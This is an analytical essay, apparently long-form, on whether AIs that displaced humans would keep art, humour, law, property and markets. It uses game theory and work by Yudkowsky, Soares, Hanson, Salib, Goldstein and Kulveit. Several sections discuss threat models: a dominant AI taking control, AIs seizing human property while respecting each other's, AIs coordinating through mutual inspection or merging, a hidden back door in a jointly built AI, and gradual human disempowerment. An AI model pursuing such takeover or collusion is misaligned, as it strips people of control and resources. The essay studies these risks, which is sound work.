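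Art might also train perception and skill. A child who draws learns to look carefully, and stories let people rehearse situations they have never faced. In *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, Yudkowsky and Soares consider a similar argument that AIs might be expected to have a sense of beauty because mathematicians use one to make discoveries. They reject this conclusion for the same reason they reject the one about curiosity. AIs do need training, but once one has learned a skill, its copies have it too, whereas every human child has to start again. AIs would need less practice and could choose exercises for what they teach, even if nobody would enjoy them.

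### A display and an audit

Suppose some AIs are more able than others, but customers can't tell which. Any AI gains 10 if customers believe it is able. Composing an intricate piece of music uses resources worth 6 for an able AI and 12 for a less able one, because the less able one needs many more attempts. An able AI that composes therefore comes out ahead by 10 − 6 = 4. A less able one would end up with 10 − 12 = −2, so it doesn't compose. Since only able AIs compose, customers can correctly take composing as a sign of ability.

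The music works as a signal whether or not the customers enjoy it, because being believed is worth more than composing costs the able and less than it costs everyone else. If being believed were worth 13, the less able, for whom composing costs 12, would gain 1 by doing it too. The music would then no longer distinguish anyone, and the able would have to write something harder.

Now suppose an auditor charges 1 to inspect an AI and certifies it only if it is able. An able AI gains 10 − 1 = 9 with a certificate, compared with 4 from composing. A less able AI would fail the inspection and lose the fee, so it doesn't apply. The able AIs stop composing, although they still could, because a certificate brings them the same customers for 5 less. Any reliable audit that cost less than 6 would have the same effect.

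Bostrom argues that, for advanced minds in general, a certificate can be as hard to fake as an extravagant display, yet take far fewer resources to send when it is true.

The example assumes an auditor that is always right and honest. If the auditor wrongly passed one in five less able applicants, and customers still trusted its certificates, a less able AI would gain 10 × 0.2 − 1 = 1 on average by applying. Any error rate above one in ten would attract impostors. A less able AI would also pay a bribe of up to 9 on top of the fee for a false certificate, so to stay honest the auditor must stand to lose more than 9 by selling one. The auditors may themselves need auditing. If preventing errors and bribery raised the cost of a believable certificate above 6, the able AIs would go back to music.

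But music would need some checking as well, because a less able AI could copy another's composition with almost no effort, whereas a peacock can't borrow another peacock's tail. Customers would have to find out who wrote the music, which might require an auditor.

A better reason to expect displays is that ability at new tasks is hard to certify. An auditor can test an AI on known problems, but a customer may need help with an unforeseen one. Inspecting the AI's code would help only if the inspector could work out how the AI would handle something unfamiliar. Original work is useful evidence of this ability, but it need not be art. A new proof would show originality too, as would a better battery, which the customer could also use.

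Bostrom has two other doubts about whether display would preserve art. One is that many displays in nature help animals attract mates, while advanced minds may reproduce without sex. This doubt matters less if human music has little to do with courtship. He also wonders whether future displays would be more like a nightingale's song or a toad's croak. Displays can be worthless in themselves, as when Kwakiutl chiefs in the American Northwest competed at potlatch ceremonies by publicly destroying vast amounts of wealth.

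It is easy to imagine computers signalling their resources to each other without art. Bitcoin already requires computers to use electricity on calculations that have no other purpose before its network accepts the blocks of transactions they propose. Other computers can check the results almost instantly, without having to agree on whether they are beautiful.

### Music across human societies

The broadest evidence on how common music is comes from *Universality and diversity in human song* (2019), by Mehr, Singh, Pinker and colleagues. They searched a database of anthropologists' writings on 315 societies and found descriptions of music for 309 of them. Other documents showed that the remaining six had music too.

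Researchers collected 4,709 descriptions of song performances from 60 societies, which were chosen to represent the world's cultures regardless of whether they were known to have music. All 60 had songs with words. The performances differed mainly in how formal, lively and religious they were. They varied about six times as much within a typical society as between societies, so societies did not specialise in one kind of song, such as dance tunes or prayers.

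Mehr and colleagues also tested 20 ideas about what singing is associated with, using both keyword searches and the subject tags that human coders had attached to the texts. Both methods linked song to 14 of the 20, including dance, infant care, healing and mourning. Only the keyword searches linked it to group bonding, war and love. This slightly weakens theories based on bonding, alliances and courtship, but some of the tags fitted poorly, such as "arranging a marriage", which was the closest one to love songs.

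In the same study, 29,357 visitors to a website listened to some of 118 field recordings from 86 societies and guessed whether each was a dance song, a lullaby, a healing song or a love song. They were right 42.4% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. They did best on dance songs, at 54.4%, and barely beat chance on love songs, at 26.2%. This means people can partly tell what an unfamiliar song is for by listening to it.

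Later fieldwork suggests that a society can lack some of the most widespread kinds of music. Manvir Singh, who also worked on the 2019 study, and Kim Hill drew on 43 years of research with the Northern Aché of Paraguay. They know of no anthropologist who has seen the group dance or sing to infants, according to UC Davis' *Study suggests dance and lullabies aren't universal human behaviors*. Adults sing alone, except for the church singing that missionaries introduced. Nautilus reports that the men sing mainly about hunting and the women about loved ones who have died. Babies still need calming, and a photograph in ASU News' *New research suggests lullabies and dancing are not universal* (2025) shows a mother calming her baby by tickling, so even humans can soothe infants without lullabies.

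Singh and Hill think the Northern Aché may once have had lullabies and group music and lost them after epidemics and forced settlement on a reservation. The group also lost the ability to make fire, and kept burning sticks alight instead. The loss of a practice shows that people have to learn it from one another, but it doesn't show that the practice was useless, since making fire is useful.

Lullabies may still be useful to the people who sing them. A field study of BaYaka foragers, *Music production and its role in coalition signaling during foraging contexts* (2023), found that women were more likely to sing when they carried a baby than when someone else on the trip looked after it. This fits the theory that singing signals to a baby that the singer is paying attention, but it also fits the simpler idea that singing keeps babies quiet.

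Music's universality among humans is poor evidence that AIs would find it useful. Mehr and colleagues estimate that at least 99.4% of human societies have music, but the 315 societies behind that estimate are not independent tests, because their members all have the same kind of brain. Music could be universal because it is a by-product of that brain, or because it solves a problem that all humans have and AIs lack, such as how to care for babies that stay helpless for years. Songbirds and some insects also sing, but they do so to win mates or defend territory, and unlike AIs they cannot send each other certificates instead.

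### Humour

Humour is the hardest case for the functional view because, as Yudkowsky and Soares point out, scientists still disagree about what role it evolved to fill. With curiosity, the useful part is investigation, and one can ask whether AIs would need that too. Yudkowsky and Soares think humour's role must have been very specific and dependent on accidents of human prehistory, so they don't expect humour to survive if AIs with very different goals take over. That inference is somewhat hasty, since a role scientists haven't agreed on could turn out to be a general one. But until someone identifies what humour does, the functional view gives no reason to expect it among AIs.

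One possible purpose of humour is bonding. Savage and colleagues cite Robin Dunbar's suggestion that laughter helped great apes and humans bond in fairly large groups, though they add that it is hard to get a big group laughing and keep it laughing. Bonding explains laughter better than it explains jokes, which other apes do not tell. AIs might also have other ways to become loyal.

Wit might instead be a signal of intelligence. A funny reply to an unexpected remark is hard to prepare, so a quick joke could be good evidence of ability at new tasks. AIs could get similar evidence by setting one another surprise puzzles, which wouldn't have to be funny. Alternatively, amusement might reward people for noticing mistaken assumptions, since many jokes lead the listener into one and then expose it. AIs will need to notice their mistakes, but a program can flag a contradiction without being amused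 by it.

AIs are more likely to inherit humour from people. Human writing is full of jokes, and an AI that learns from it and works with people has some reason to be funny, but that reason would disappear if the people did. AIs that had come to value jokes for their own sake might keep telling them if competition left them time. Yudkowsky and Soares also allow that an AI could develop its own trait distantly resembling a sense of humour, although no human would get the jokes.

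## Whether a society of AIs would need law, property and markets

Economists have a fairly good idea of what courts and markets are for. Law, property and markets help people cope with scattered knowledge, the effort of arranging exchanges, the temptation to break promises, and the fact that people often want the same things. AIs would need these institutions, or substitutes for them, if such problems arise in any large group whose members want different things. If the problems instead come from human weaknesses such as poor memory and slow arithmetic, AIs could avoid them and do without the institutions.

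### Scattered knowledge, costly exchange and scarce iron

The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that nobody can know everything needed to run an economy, and that prices make up for this. If a tin mine closes, tin becomes more expensive, and manufacturers who have never heard of the mine use less of it. The philosopher Simon Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib, in *Liberalism Forever* (2026), use Hayek's argument to defend markets in a far future full of AIs. They concede that computers can help a central planner combine information, but argue that obtaining it is harder. Workers and consumers can't put much of what they know into words and reveal it only by choosing among goods at various prices, and some of the information may not exist until they choose.

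That difficulty arises partly because people can't hand over their experience, such as a plumber's twenty years of work. An AI can send a planner a copy of itself that includes its experience. The planner could then offer the copy a thousand hypothetical prices and record what it chose.

Distance would be harder to get around. A radio signal takes between about 3 and 22 minutes to reach Mars, and more than four years to reach the nearest star. To an AI that thinks a thousand times as fast as a person, a 20-minute delay would be like a two-week wait. By the time a planner on Earth had studied a copy of the AI that runs a Martian mine, the original would know things that the copy didn't, so the original would have to make many decisions on its own.

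But local decisions do not require separate owners. A single dominant AI could let each outpost make its own decisions and tell it what an extra tonne of steel or hour of computing was worth elsewhere. Those figures would work as prices, although nobody would own anything. Hayek's argument therefore implies that nearly any large system has a reason to use something like prices, but property and markets also need parties who want different things.

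Another economist, Ronald Coase, studied the cost of arranging exchange. Suppose smoke from a factory does $100 worth of damage to a laundry, and a filter costs $60. The factory will buy the filter if the laundry has a right to clean air, and the laundry will pay for it if the factory has a right to make smoke. When bargaining is free, the filter is installed either way. In real life the neighbours may be numerous or hard to find, or may lie about the damage, and then the deal falls through.

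Goldstein and Salib expect AI to lower these costs by making it easier to check quality, detect fraud and make believable commitments. This would make markets work better, but it could also make large organisations easier to run, so it is hard to say whether AIs would rely more on trade or on management. AIs that traded would still need rights, because the laundry and the factory can't strike a deal until it is clear which of them holds the right they are bargaining over.

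Conflict over resources depends least on human weakness. If one AI wants iron for paperclips and another wants it for cubes, the supply is limited however clever they are. Property lets them divide it without fighting. Goldstein and Salib argue that trade could continue after they had divided everything. Even if each valued every tonne equally and didn't mind waiting, so that no swap of resources could benefit both, they could still gain by specialising. One civilisation might research propulsion while another worked out how to turn matter into computers. Both would end up with more, because the universe is expanding and every year of delay puts more of it out of reach.

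*Liberalism Forever* mainly argues that markets would be the best arrangement. But AIs might not adopt the best arrangement. It also argues that even a perfect planner could not beat an ideal market, because under ideal conditions nobody can improve on a market's outcome for one party without harming another. A perfect planner could match that outcome, though, so AIs that trusted such a planner would have no reason to prefer the market.

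### Keeping promises

Suppose two AIs make a deal, and each can keep it or cheat. If both keep it, each gets 3 points. If both cheat, each gets 1. If only one cheats, the cheater gets 5 and the other gets 0. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Each AI does better by cheating whatever the other does, since 5 is more than 3 and 1 is more than 0. Two AIs that deal only once will therefore both cheat and get 1 point each, although they could have had 3 each by keeping the deal.

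They can do better if they expect to keep dealing. Say each AI gives every round a weight of δ relative to the round before, where δ is between 0 and 1. Each keeps its promises until the other cheats, and then cheats forever. An AI that always keeps its promises gets 3 + 3δ + 3δ² + ..., which adds up to 3/(1 − δ). An AI that cheats at once gets 5 now and 1 in every later round, or 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Honesty pays at least as well when

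3 ≥ 5(1 − δ) + δ,

which simplifies to δ ≥ 0.5. With δ at 0.9, honesty is worth 30 and cheating 14. With δ at 0.4, honesty is worth 5 and cheating about 5.7, so the threat of retaliation is too weak.

This argument doesn't depend on the players being human. AIs might be more patient than people, which would raise δ, the weight a player gives to future rounds. But δ also includes the chance of meeting the same partner again, and in a population of a billion AIs, many deals would be between strangers. If the chance of another round is only one in ten, δ is at most 0.1 even for a perfectly patient AI. A shared record of who has cheated would help, but somebody would have to check the complaints, and an AI with a bad record might come back under a new name.

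*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) describes three ways in which institutions can help: they can link one game to others, change the payoffs, or make commitments binding. A court can change the payoffs, for example by making a cheat pay its victim the 3 that the victim would have received. The cheat is left with 5 − 3 = 2, so it would have done better to keep its promise and get 3, even in a single deal with a stranger. If victims win only a fraction *p* of their cases, a cheat expects 5 − 3*p*, which is still less than 3 as long as *p* is above two thirds. But suing must cost victims less than they expect to recover, and the cheat must own something that the court can take.

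### Reading the other side's mind

Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that AIs would need courts for this. In *Won’t AIs need the rule of law?*, also in the online supplement to their book, they suggest, much as Bostrom does, that AIs could inspect one another's minds instead.

Open-source game theory studies an idealized version of this possibility, in which each player submits a program that can read the other's code before it acts. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) describes a program called CliqueBot, which cooperates only if the other program's code is identical to its own. If both players submit CliqueBot, each gets 3. If one player switches to any other program, CliqueBot cheats and that player gets at most 1. Cooperation is therefore stable even in a single round with no court to enforce it.

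CliqueBot is brittle because a program that behaves identically but has one extra blank line will fail the test. Another program, DupocBot, searches for a mathematical proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, and cheats if it finds none within a set length. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, showed that two DupocBots cooperate with each other if the permitted proofs are long enough. This isn't obvious, since each would seem to need a proof about the other, which depends on a proof about itself. Critch, Dennis and Russell also warn that game theorists still find the outcomes of even single games like this counterintuitive.

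Such proofs work for small programs written to be easy to reason about. Glass (2026), in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, considers it hopeless in practice to verify an arbitrary program written by an adversary. In a 2013 tournament where programs could read one another's code, the top three ignored it and played at random. Today's AIs are much harder to read than those programs. *Why should we expect AIs to coordinate well?* compares AIs reading each other's code to people trying to build trust by looking at each other's MRI scans.

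Yudkowsky and Soares answer that AIs could redesign themselves to be easier to check. They admit this might be a lot of trouble, but think it would be worthwhile if it made promises completely reliable. That seems reasonable for AIs much more capable than current ones.

Imperfect inspection might also be enough for many deals. In experiments with simple programs, Duclaux and colleagues found that cooperation increased as the programs learned more about one another, even when they could not see everything. Suppose that honest AIs always pass inspection and that a fraction *e* of cheats slip through. A cheat gets 5 if it slips through and 1 if it is caught, so its expected payoff is 1 + 4*e*. This is more than the honest payoff of 3 only if *e* is above one half, so even a rather poor inspector would be enough. But if a successful cheat gained 100, its expected payoff would be 1 + 99*e*, and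 cheating would be the better choice once slightly more than 2% of cheats got through. Large deals therefore need either much better inspection than small ones or a court to turn to when inspection fails.

Inspecting one another would also take a lot of work in a large society. A million AIs form about 500 billion pairs, though most of those pairs would never deal with each other, and one inspection could cover any number of copies for as long as they stayed identical. Copies diverge as they learn, and an inspection reveals only what an AI intends at the time, so the AIs would have to repeat their inspections. It would take less work for a shared inspector to examine each AI after every major change and issue a certificate. That inspector would need public records, a definition of cheating, and a way for AIs to appeal against its mistakes, which together make up a good part of a legal system.

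Mutual inspection also doesn't resolve honest disagreements. Suppose an AI promises to deliver "usable" steel, the shipment is slightly brittle, and the parties disagree about whether it is usable. Inspection could show that both are sincere, but they would still need someone to decide who pays. They could write more detailed contracts than people do, but two AIs that learn different things will sometimes meet a case neither foresaw.

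### What hidden values do to a trade

Inspection might be more useful for bargaining. Suppose a seller has an item that is worth *c* to it and *v* to a buyer. Both numbers are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and each side knows only its own. Both can gain from a trade whenever *v* is higher than *c*, which is half the time. If they made every such trade, their average combined gain would be 1/6, counting the cases with no trade as zero.

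AIs that trade with each other will miss some beneficial trades because the buyer has a reason to understate how much it values the item, and the seller has a reason to overstate it. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that this problem has no complete solution. As *Approximately Efficient Bilateral Trade* (2021) explains, when the buyer's and seller's possible values overlap, no trading rule can capture all the gains if the traders are self-interested, can refuse to take part, and receive no outside subsidy.

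In this example, the best possible rule produces a trade only when *v* exceeds *c* by at least 1/4. A positive gap of size *d* between the two values has density 1 − *d*, so the average gain is

∫ *d*(1 − *d*) d*d*, taken from 1/4 to 1, = 9/64.

Taking the same integral from 0 gives the full possible gain, 1/6, so the traders get about 84% of it.

Sealed offers can achieve this. The buyer and seller each write down a price, and if the buyer's is higher, they trade at the midpoint. If the item is worth *v* to the buyer and *c* to the seller, offering 2*v*/3 + 1/12 and asking for 2*c*/3 + 1/4 are best replies to each other. If the item is worth 0.5 to the seller and 0.7 to the buyer, the seller asks for about 0.58 and the buyer offers 0.55. They fail to trade, although both would have gained at a price of 0.6. Seven in sixteen worthwhile trades fail this way, but they are the ones with the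 least to gain, so the total loss is fairly small.

AIs that could read each other's true values could recover the missing 16% by trading whenever *v* is above *c*, at a price halfway between the two. However, buyers with values above about 0.85 would prefer sealed offers. A buyer that values the item at 1, for example, expects to gain about 0.28 from sealed offers but only 0.25 if inspection reveals its value. The traders would do best to agree to inspection before they learned their own values, but they would then need a way to enforce the agreement.

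The advantage of inspection is also limited, because the best trading rule without it always captures at least half of the possible gain. Liu, Qin and colleagues (2026) proved this in *Second-Best Bilateral Trade is 1/2 Efficient* for any independent distributions of the buyer's and seller's values. The loss can be much smaller when there are many traders. *Robustness in Mechanism Design* (2026) describes a simple rule that gives up at most the least valuable trade. With *k* profitable trades available, it captures at least 1 − 1/*k* of the gains, or 99% when there are a hundred. Inspection would therefore matter most for unusual goods with few buyers and sellers. AIs that inspected each other before agreeing on a price would still be trading, so inspection would improve their markets without removing the need for them.

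### Merging instead of trading

AIs could do without markets and contracts more completely if they stopped being separate parties. Yudkowsky and Soares describe several ways this might happen. One AI might make a breakthrough and take control before any rival could catch up. Several AIs might fuse their minds, or jointly build a successor to pursue a combination of their goals. They consider it a hard call whether a single dominant AI will emerge.

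The computer engineer Wei Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, compares such AIs to two companies that want to cooperate. If the companies trade, they have to bargain, enforce their contracts, and accept that each will hide information from the other. If they merge, they avoid some of this but have more trouble with managers and employees who pursue their own interests. AIs might avoid both problems by building a new AI to maximise a weighted average of their goals, checking it carefully during construction, and handing over everything they owned. The new AI would have no employees with interests of their own. Dai concludes that any society of AIs might voluntarily merge into one. In a later post, *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost*, he adds that AIs able to do this would have no reason to use laws to keep the peace among themselves.

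Two AIs that merge could find it hard to agree on the new AI's goals. Suppose one wants paperclips and the other wants cubes, a tonne of steel makes 1,000 of either, and each AI values every extra item it wants as much as the last. If the merged AI gives paperclips a weight of 0.51 and cubes 0.49, it will make only paperclips. If the weights are equal, it will have no preference among mixtures. To guarantee that each gets something, the original AIs would have to write a division of the steel into the merged AI's goals. This division would be rather like property, except that there would be no owner who could later sell a share or sue over it.

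Other objections concern whether AIs could merge. *Why should we expect AIs to coordinate well?* points out that AIs, like people, may not have explicit goals that anyone could average. In *The case for AI property rights*, Guive argues that one party could hide a back door in a jointly built AI, and that a less skilled party might not find it. Handing over one's assets first is also dangerous. Dai himself suggests that if merging requires a trusted third party, it might stop at two large groups, because nobody else would be left to serve as the third party.

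Merging is a better reason than inspection to doubt that AIs would have law. AIs that can inspect one another still have disputes and gain from trade, but fully merged AIs have nobody to dispute or trade with. Merging is also much riskier than inspection, because each AI has to give up all its independent power based on one inspection. AIs might well spend a long time able to inspect one another quite accurately but unwilling to take that risk, and during that time they would have uses for contracts.

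### Starting out in human courts

AIs would also start out in a world with courts. In *Superintelligence and Law*, Kolt (2026) imagines a founder running a startup with a team of AI agents. One agent buys market data under a contract, another licenses a patent, and if the data never arrives, the first agent may try to sue. AIs cannot currently sue in their own name, but Kolt notes that they can already hire people through websites made for that purpose. Kolt expects AIs to be bound by law, to use it for their own ends, and increasingly to write and enforce it.

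This is good evidence that AIs will use law while they deal with people and companies that use it, but weaker evidence that they would keep it after displacing people, because the agent signs a contract partly to satisfy the data seller.

AIs that kept law might also change it greatly. Kolt suggests that they could revise rules faster than people could learn them, give their reasons in a language that only AIs understood, and demand precautions that no human could take. Rules that adapted to each case in real time would be neither general nor public, and Kolt thinks they would no longer count as law. AIs might disagree, since an AI that can read a new legal code every day needs stable rules less than a person does. But AIs would still need to know the rules before acting, because otherwise nobody could rely on a promise.

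Kolt also questions whether punishment would work on AIs, whose motives may differ greatly from those of people and companies. Prison would do little to deter a program with a hundred copies. But having to pay damages, as in the earlier example, deters any party that wants to keep its resources, and competition would tend to leave such AIs in charge.

### Whether AIs' law would protect people

AIs could have excellent courts that did not protect people. Robin Hanson, the economist who calls AIs humanity's descendants, hopes to avoid this by having humans and AIs share one legal system. In *Prefer Law To Values*, he compares people living among far more capable robots to retirees choosing a country to live in. Retirees have few useful skills, so they mostly care whether the locals will respect their property. If robots used the same law to keep the peace with people as they used among themselves,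 people could live comfortably on their "retirement income".

Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a city whose laws give mice most of the property and all the big decisions. The mice vote by running over a board with options written on it, and the human residents have to obey. Nobody could predict when the humans would revolt, but they would soon hold almost all the power, because only they could enforce the rules that put the mice in charge. Taking power and property from the mice wouldn't make the humans distrust one another, just as a farmer's neighbours don't think he is a thief for taking eggs from a hen. AIs might likewise take everything that belonged to people while still respecting each other's property.

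Before *Liberalism Forever*, Salib and Goldstein proposed in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026) that trade could keep humans and AIs at peace. The article describes the two sides as players in a prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs as the earlier example, multiplied by a thousand. If both attack, each gets 1,000. If neither attacks, each gets 3,000. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. Neither the threat of retaliation nor a treaty helps here, because a successful attack would leave nobody to retaliate or sue.

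Salib and Goldstein first consider giving AIs a right not to be switched off. Humans would go on exploiting AIs but treat them a little better, so that the AIs would prefer to obey. This works only if humans can give AIs more than the 1,000 they would get by fighting and still keep more than 3,000. That is possible if a lone attack is worth 5,000, but not if it is worth 3,999. Humans would also be tempted to withdraw the right later, because everything it gives the AIs comes out of the humans' share.

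They think giving AIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue would work better, because trade benefits both sides. For example, humans might give AIs computing power in return for a cure for a cancer. No single deal would be worth fighting over, and many years of such deals could be worth more than winning a war.

This requires people to have something that AIs want. They might, even if AIs were better at everything. Suppose that in an hour an AI can produce 1,000 designs or inspect 10 machines, while a person can produce one design or inspect one machine. The AI gives up 100 designs for each inspection it does, so it gains by trading the person fewer than 100 designs for an inspection. Economists call this comparative advantage. But the person also uses land and energy. If what the person uses in an hour could run another AI for more than six minutes, that AI could do more than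 one inspection with it, and AIs with no scruples would do better to take it. In *Liberalism Forever*, Goldstein and Salib acknowledge that human wages could fall if AIs needed the same scarce resources that keep people alive.

Guive gives a reason for AIs to respect human property that does not depend on human labour. The other 49 American states could amend the constitution, strip Alaskans of their rights and divide about $1 trillion of their property. Guive thinks the main reason they don't is that everyone else would wonder who was next, and would stop working and investing. He cites the economic collapse under War Communism in Soviet Russia. AIs that robbed people would likewise worry about which of them might be next. Hanson makes a similar point in *Let’s Not Kill All The Lawyers*, and adds that a targeted group with many ties to the rest of society would hear of the plan early and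 could suggest other victims.

The argument is strongest when people own little. If AIs own 99% of everything and people own the other 1%, robbing people makes AIs only about 1% richer, so even a small loss of confidence in property would outweigh the gain. If people own half, robbing them doubles what the AIs have.

However, the robbers may not bear the loss. Suppose a gang of AIs that owns 5% of the economy seizes the 1% that belongs to people, and the alarm reduces the value of everything by 2%. The gang's holdings rise from 5% to 5.88% of the economy's original value, while the other AIs' holdings fall from 94% to about 92%. The other AIs have a reason to stop the gang only if they expect the alarm to spread. If they all understand that the gang robs only humans, they may feel no more alarm than the farmer's neighbours.

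Guive accepts that AIs could settle on a rule that only AIs, or only parties above some level of skill at coordination, can own property. He thinks this is less likely if many kinds of AI develop gradually and work in mixed organisations with people, because the line between humans and AIs would then be only one of many possible dividing lines, and more likely if a powerful society of AIs meets human society suddenly. That seems right, but the mixing would protect people only while it lasts. After AIs have displaced people from nearly all work, the line between those who work and those who only own things would be very easy to see.

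Greater transparency would not settle whether a society of AIs would need law, property and markets. Glass ran a tournament in which nine strategies, written in plain English, took turns deciding whether to share a sum of money or keep it. A language model read both players' texts and worked out what each strategy would do. A strategy that shared only with strategies that would share with it came first, and the one that always kept the money came last.

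Of the two strategies just behind the winner, one refused to share with players that share with everyone, because such players reward cheats. The other protected them by treating each player as that player would treat someone who always shared. Under the tournament's scoring, exploiting these generous players raises a player's score only if they outnumber protectors by more than about five to one. People who could no longer retaliate would be in much the same position as the generous players. A society of AIs that could read one another perfectly might refuse to share with these people or might protect them, and the people's safety would depend on how many protectors there were.

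### Institutions that continue without serving people

People could also lose out without anyone breaking the law or taking their property. *Gradual Disempowerment*, by Kulveit and colleagues, argues that institutions serve people partly because people deliberately steer them, by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because institutions need people to do the work. The second reason is easy to overlook because it has always applied. Even a dictator needs soldiers, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. Officials and judges use discretion when they apply harsh rules. If AIs do these jobs, the state can keep the same constitution and elections but lose those checks.

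Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to drive people's displacement. A company that insists on human oversight will lose business to one that doesn't, and a country that insists on it may fall behind its rivals. People might try to protect themselves through politics, but companies would use their growing wealth to influence politics too. At first people might be richer than ever while their share of decisions shrank. Politicians would still pass laws, but would rely on AIs to draft and explain them. Later, AI businesses might outbid people for land and energy, leaving some people unable to afford necessities while the economy boomed.

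In this outcome courts, markets and parliaments all survive, so the functional view is right about institutions. The mouse city would still have its voting board, and the mice would still run across it, but the result of the vote would hardly matter.

Goldstein and Salib think voters would prevent this. People who lost their jobs would vote for higher taxes on AI profits and larger payments to themselves. They would then have money to spend, so companies would still make what these people wanted. Goldstein and Salib also reject Kulveit and colleagues' comparison with oil states, whose governments can ignore their citizens because they don't need to tax them. The original theory concerned states that live on income from abroad and need few people to collect it. If citizens owned the AIs, the government would need to tax those citizens, who could threaten to stop production. Norway's government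 has a lot of oil money and remains responsive to voters.

This reply is good as long as people own the AIs and can switch them off, and police and soldiers still carry out what voters decide. Those are the conditions Kulveit and colleagues worry about losing. Goldstein and Salib respond that the AIs in automated security forces might have their own goals and make demands on the country's leaders. Leaders might then have to share their wealth, but they could share it with the AIs and not the public.

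Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues treat technology as the driving force and describe only feedback that makes matters worse, so that society slides towards disaster with no serious opposition. In the past, people have organised against new technologies, redirected them and fought over them. They also act on what they expect. A bank can fail because its customers believe it will, and fear of losing control to AI could likewise cause a political upheaval, which Jedlička calls a social singularity, before AI was capable of taking control.

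Jedlička is right that the decline need not be smooth or inevitable. Kulveit and colleagues ask whether people would notice and resist, but they answer mainly by describing how pressure in one area spreads to others, and say much less about what might counter that pressure. A strike works only while employers need workers, so people who waited until they had lost their jobs to resist would probably be too late. If Jedlička is right that people react to what they expect, they might act while they still had some leverage. But a government that feared unrest would also have a reason to replace its police with AIs sooner.

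## What human history and animal societies show

Robin Hanson argues in an essay for Quillette that AIs might keep art, markets and law simply because they start out with them. He uses "genes" to mean whatever in people shapes how they and their descendants behave, and he thinks that for at least the last ten thousand years most human genes, in this sense, have been in culture rather than DNA. People are giving AIs human habits because they want AIs to deal with them and share their world. These habits include art, markets, law, awe, laughter, friendship, inquiry and democracy, and Hanson expects AIs to pass them on to their successors.

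He defends the word "descendant" in *Who Are Your "Descendants"?*, where he says a thing has descendants if it tends to cause similar things that have the same tendency. A novelist has descendants if the novel leads other people to write novels like it. Even someone who kicks a pebble into other pebbles has descendants, although the pebbles share few features with the kicker and soon stop rolling. Commenters on the post objected that biologists use the word for biological offspring, and that AIs' brains and bodies don't work like people's.

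The definition is so broad that calling AIs descendants leaves open how much they will inherit. Hanson makes a separate factual claim that AIs are now absorbing nearly everything in human culture that they can. Even if he is right, AIs would also have to pass it on accurately many times for it to last. If each generation passed on 99% of what it received, and nobody restored the rest, about 37% would be left after 100 generations.

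Hanson himself doesn't expect human values to last. In *AI is Acceleration*, he says that descendants have always changed their priorities and norms, even when their ancestors disapproved, and have eventually won most conflicts with ancestors who were still alive. He expects AIs to do both. He also thinks friendship, love, parenting and government have been sheltered from competition for a few centuries. Competition between businesses made work much more regimented, but people spent their growing wealth on keeping the rest of life free of that pressure. He expects this shelter to disappear eventually, and sooner if AIs compete for subsistence wages. Markets have already been through this competition, but friendship and democracy, which are on his list of things AIs will inherit, are among the things he should least expect AIs to keep unchanged.

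A rival account is that AIs are tools for sharing human culture, not heirs to it. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* groups large models with Wikipedia, as things that help people learn from other people, and recommends studying past technologies of this kind rather than worrying about superintelligent agents. If AIs are like libraries, which store culture but need readers to carry it on, human art and law would last only as long as people were there to use them. This account seems to fit a chatbot better than an AI that runs a business and helps train its successor, and only the second kind could displace anyone.

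### Why languages and laws are hard to change

Hanson (2016), in *Human Legacies When Robots Rule The Earth*, considers what people could do now that would still matter once robots do almost all the work. The effects of most changes fade. If someone opens an extra sandwich shop, a shop may soon close, leaving the city with as many as before. Shared languages, laws and governments last much longer because people use them to coordinate and they are hard for anyone to change.

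Switching to a better standard can be hard while others still use the old one. Suppose every AI deals equally often with every other, and a deal in the old language is worth 1 to each side. A new language makes a deal worth 1.3, but only if both sides use it. The first AI to switch has nobody to deal with. Once a share *s* of the others have switched, an AI averages 1.3*s* per possible deal if it uses the new language and 1 − *s* if it keeps the old one, so it gains by switching only if *s* is above 1/2.3, or about 43%. A language that is 30% better might never catch on, even though everyone would gain if they all switched at once.

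AIs have two ways around this that people mostly lack. The first is translation. If AIs that use different languages can still deal with each other, and translation takes *t* off the value of the deal to each side, switching is worthwhile once *s* is above *t*/(0.3 + 2*t*). With *t* at 0.02, the threshold falls from 43% to about 6%, which a modest group of early adopters could reach. The second is that a million copies of one AI could all switch at once. The difficulty of switching has kept people speaking the same language for centuries, but it might hold AIs for a much shorter time.

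Law would probably be harder to give up than language. Two AIs with different rules about late deliveries could translate each other's messages perfectly and still disagree about who should pay.

Hanson adds that slow replacement preserves more than sudden replacement. His example starts with brain emulations, which he calls "ems" and Bostrom calls uploads. Ems would be enough like people to take over their jobs without much change to the surrounding firms, professions and cities. Developers of ordinary robots would then have to make robots that fitted into the ems' economy, and might borrow parts of em brains. If ordinary robots replaced people directly, Hanson thinks the transition would be more jarring and the robots would be more likely to replace existing arrangements wholesale. His best guess is that a society of such robots would resemble today's largest software systems. Programs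 in those systems mostly request data from one another with no payments or lawsuits.

When Hanson wrote this, he expected ems within about a century, and ordinary robots that could do nearly all jobs only after two to four centuries. AI has since advanced far faster than he expected, and nobody has emulated a human brain, so ems, the gentler of his two routes, now look like the less likely one. But today's AIs learn from human writing, so they fit into human jobs better than the robots he had in mind.

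### Three conquests

Conquerors have often had to decide whether to keep the institutions of the people they ruled. Manchu armies took Beijing in 1644, and their dynasty, the Qing, ruled China until 1912. The Manchus were willing to force changes on their subjects, and ordered Chinese men to shave the front of the head and braid the rest of their hair. But they kept the examinations that selected officials and took most of their legal code from the previous dynasty. By the nineteenth century most Manchus spoke Chinese, and today hardly anyone speaks Manchu.

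The Manchus who conquered China were a tiny minority who wanted to collect taxes from a vast population. The tax registers, contracts and court records were in Chinese, and the officials had trained for years in Chinese. Learning Chinese took the Manchus much less effort than learning Manchu would have taken everyone else.

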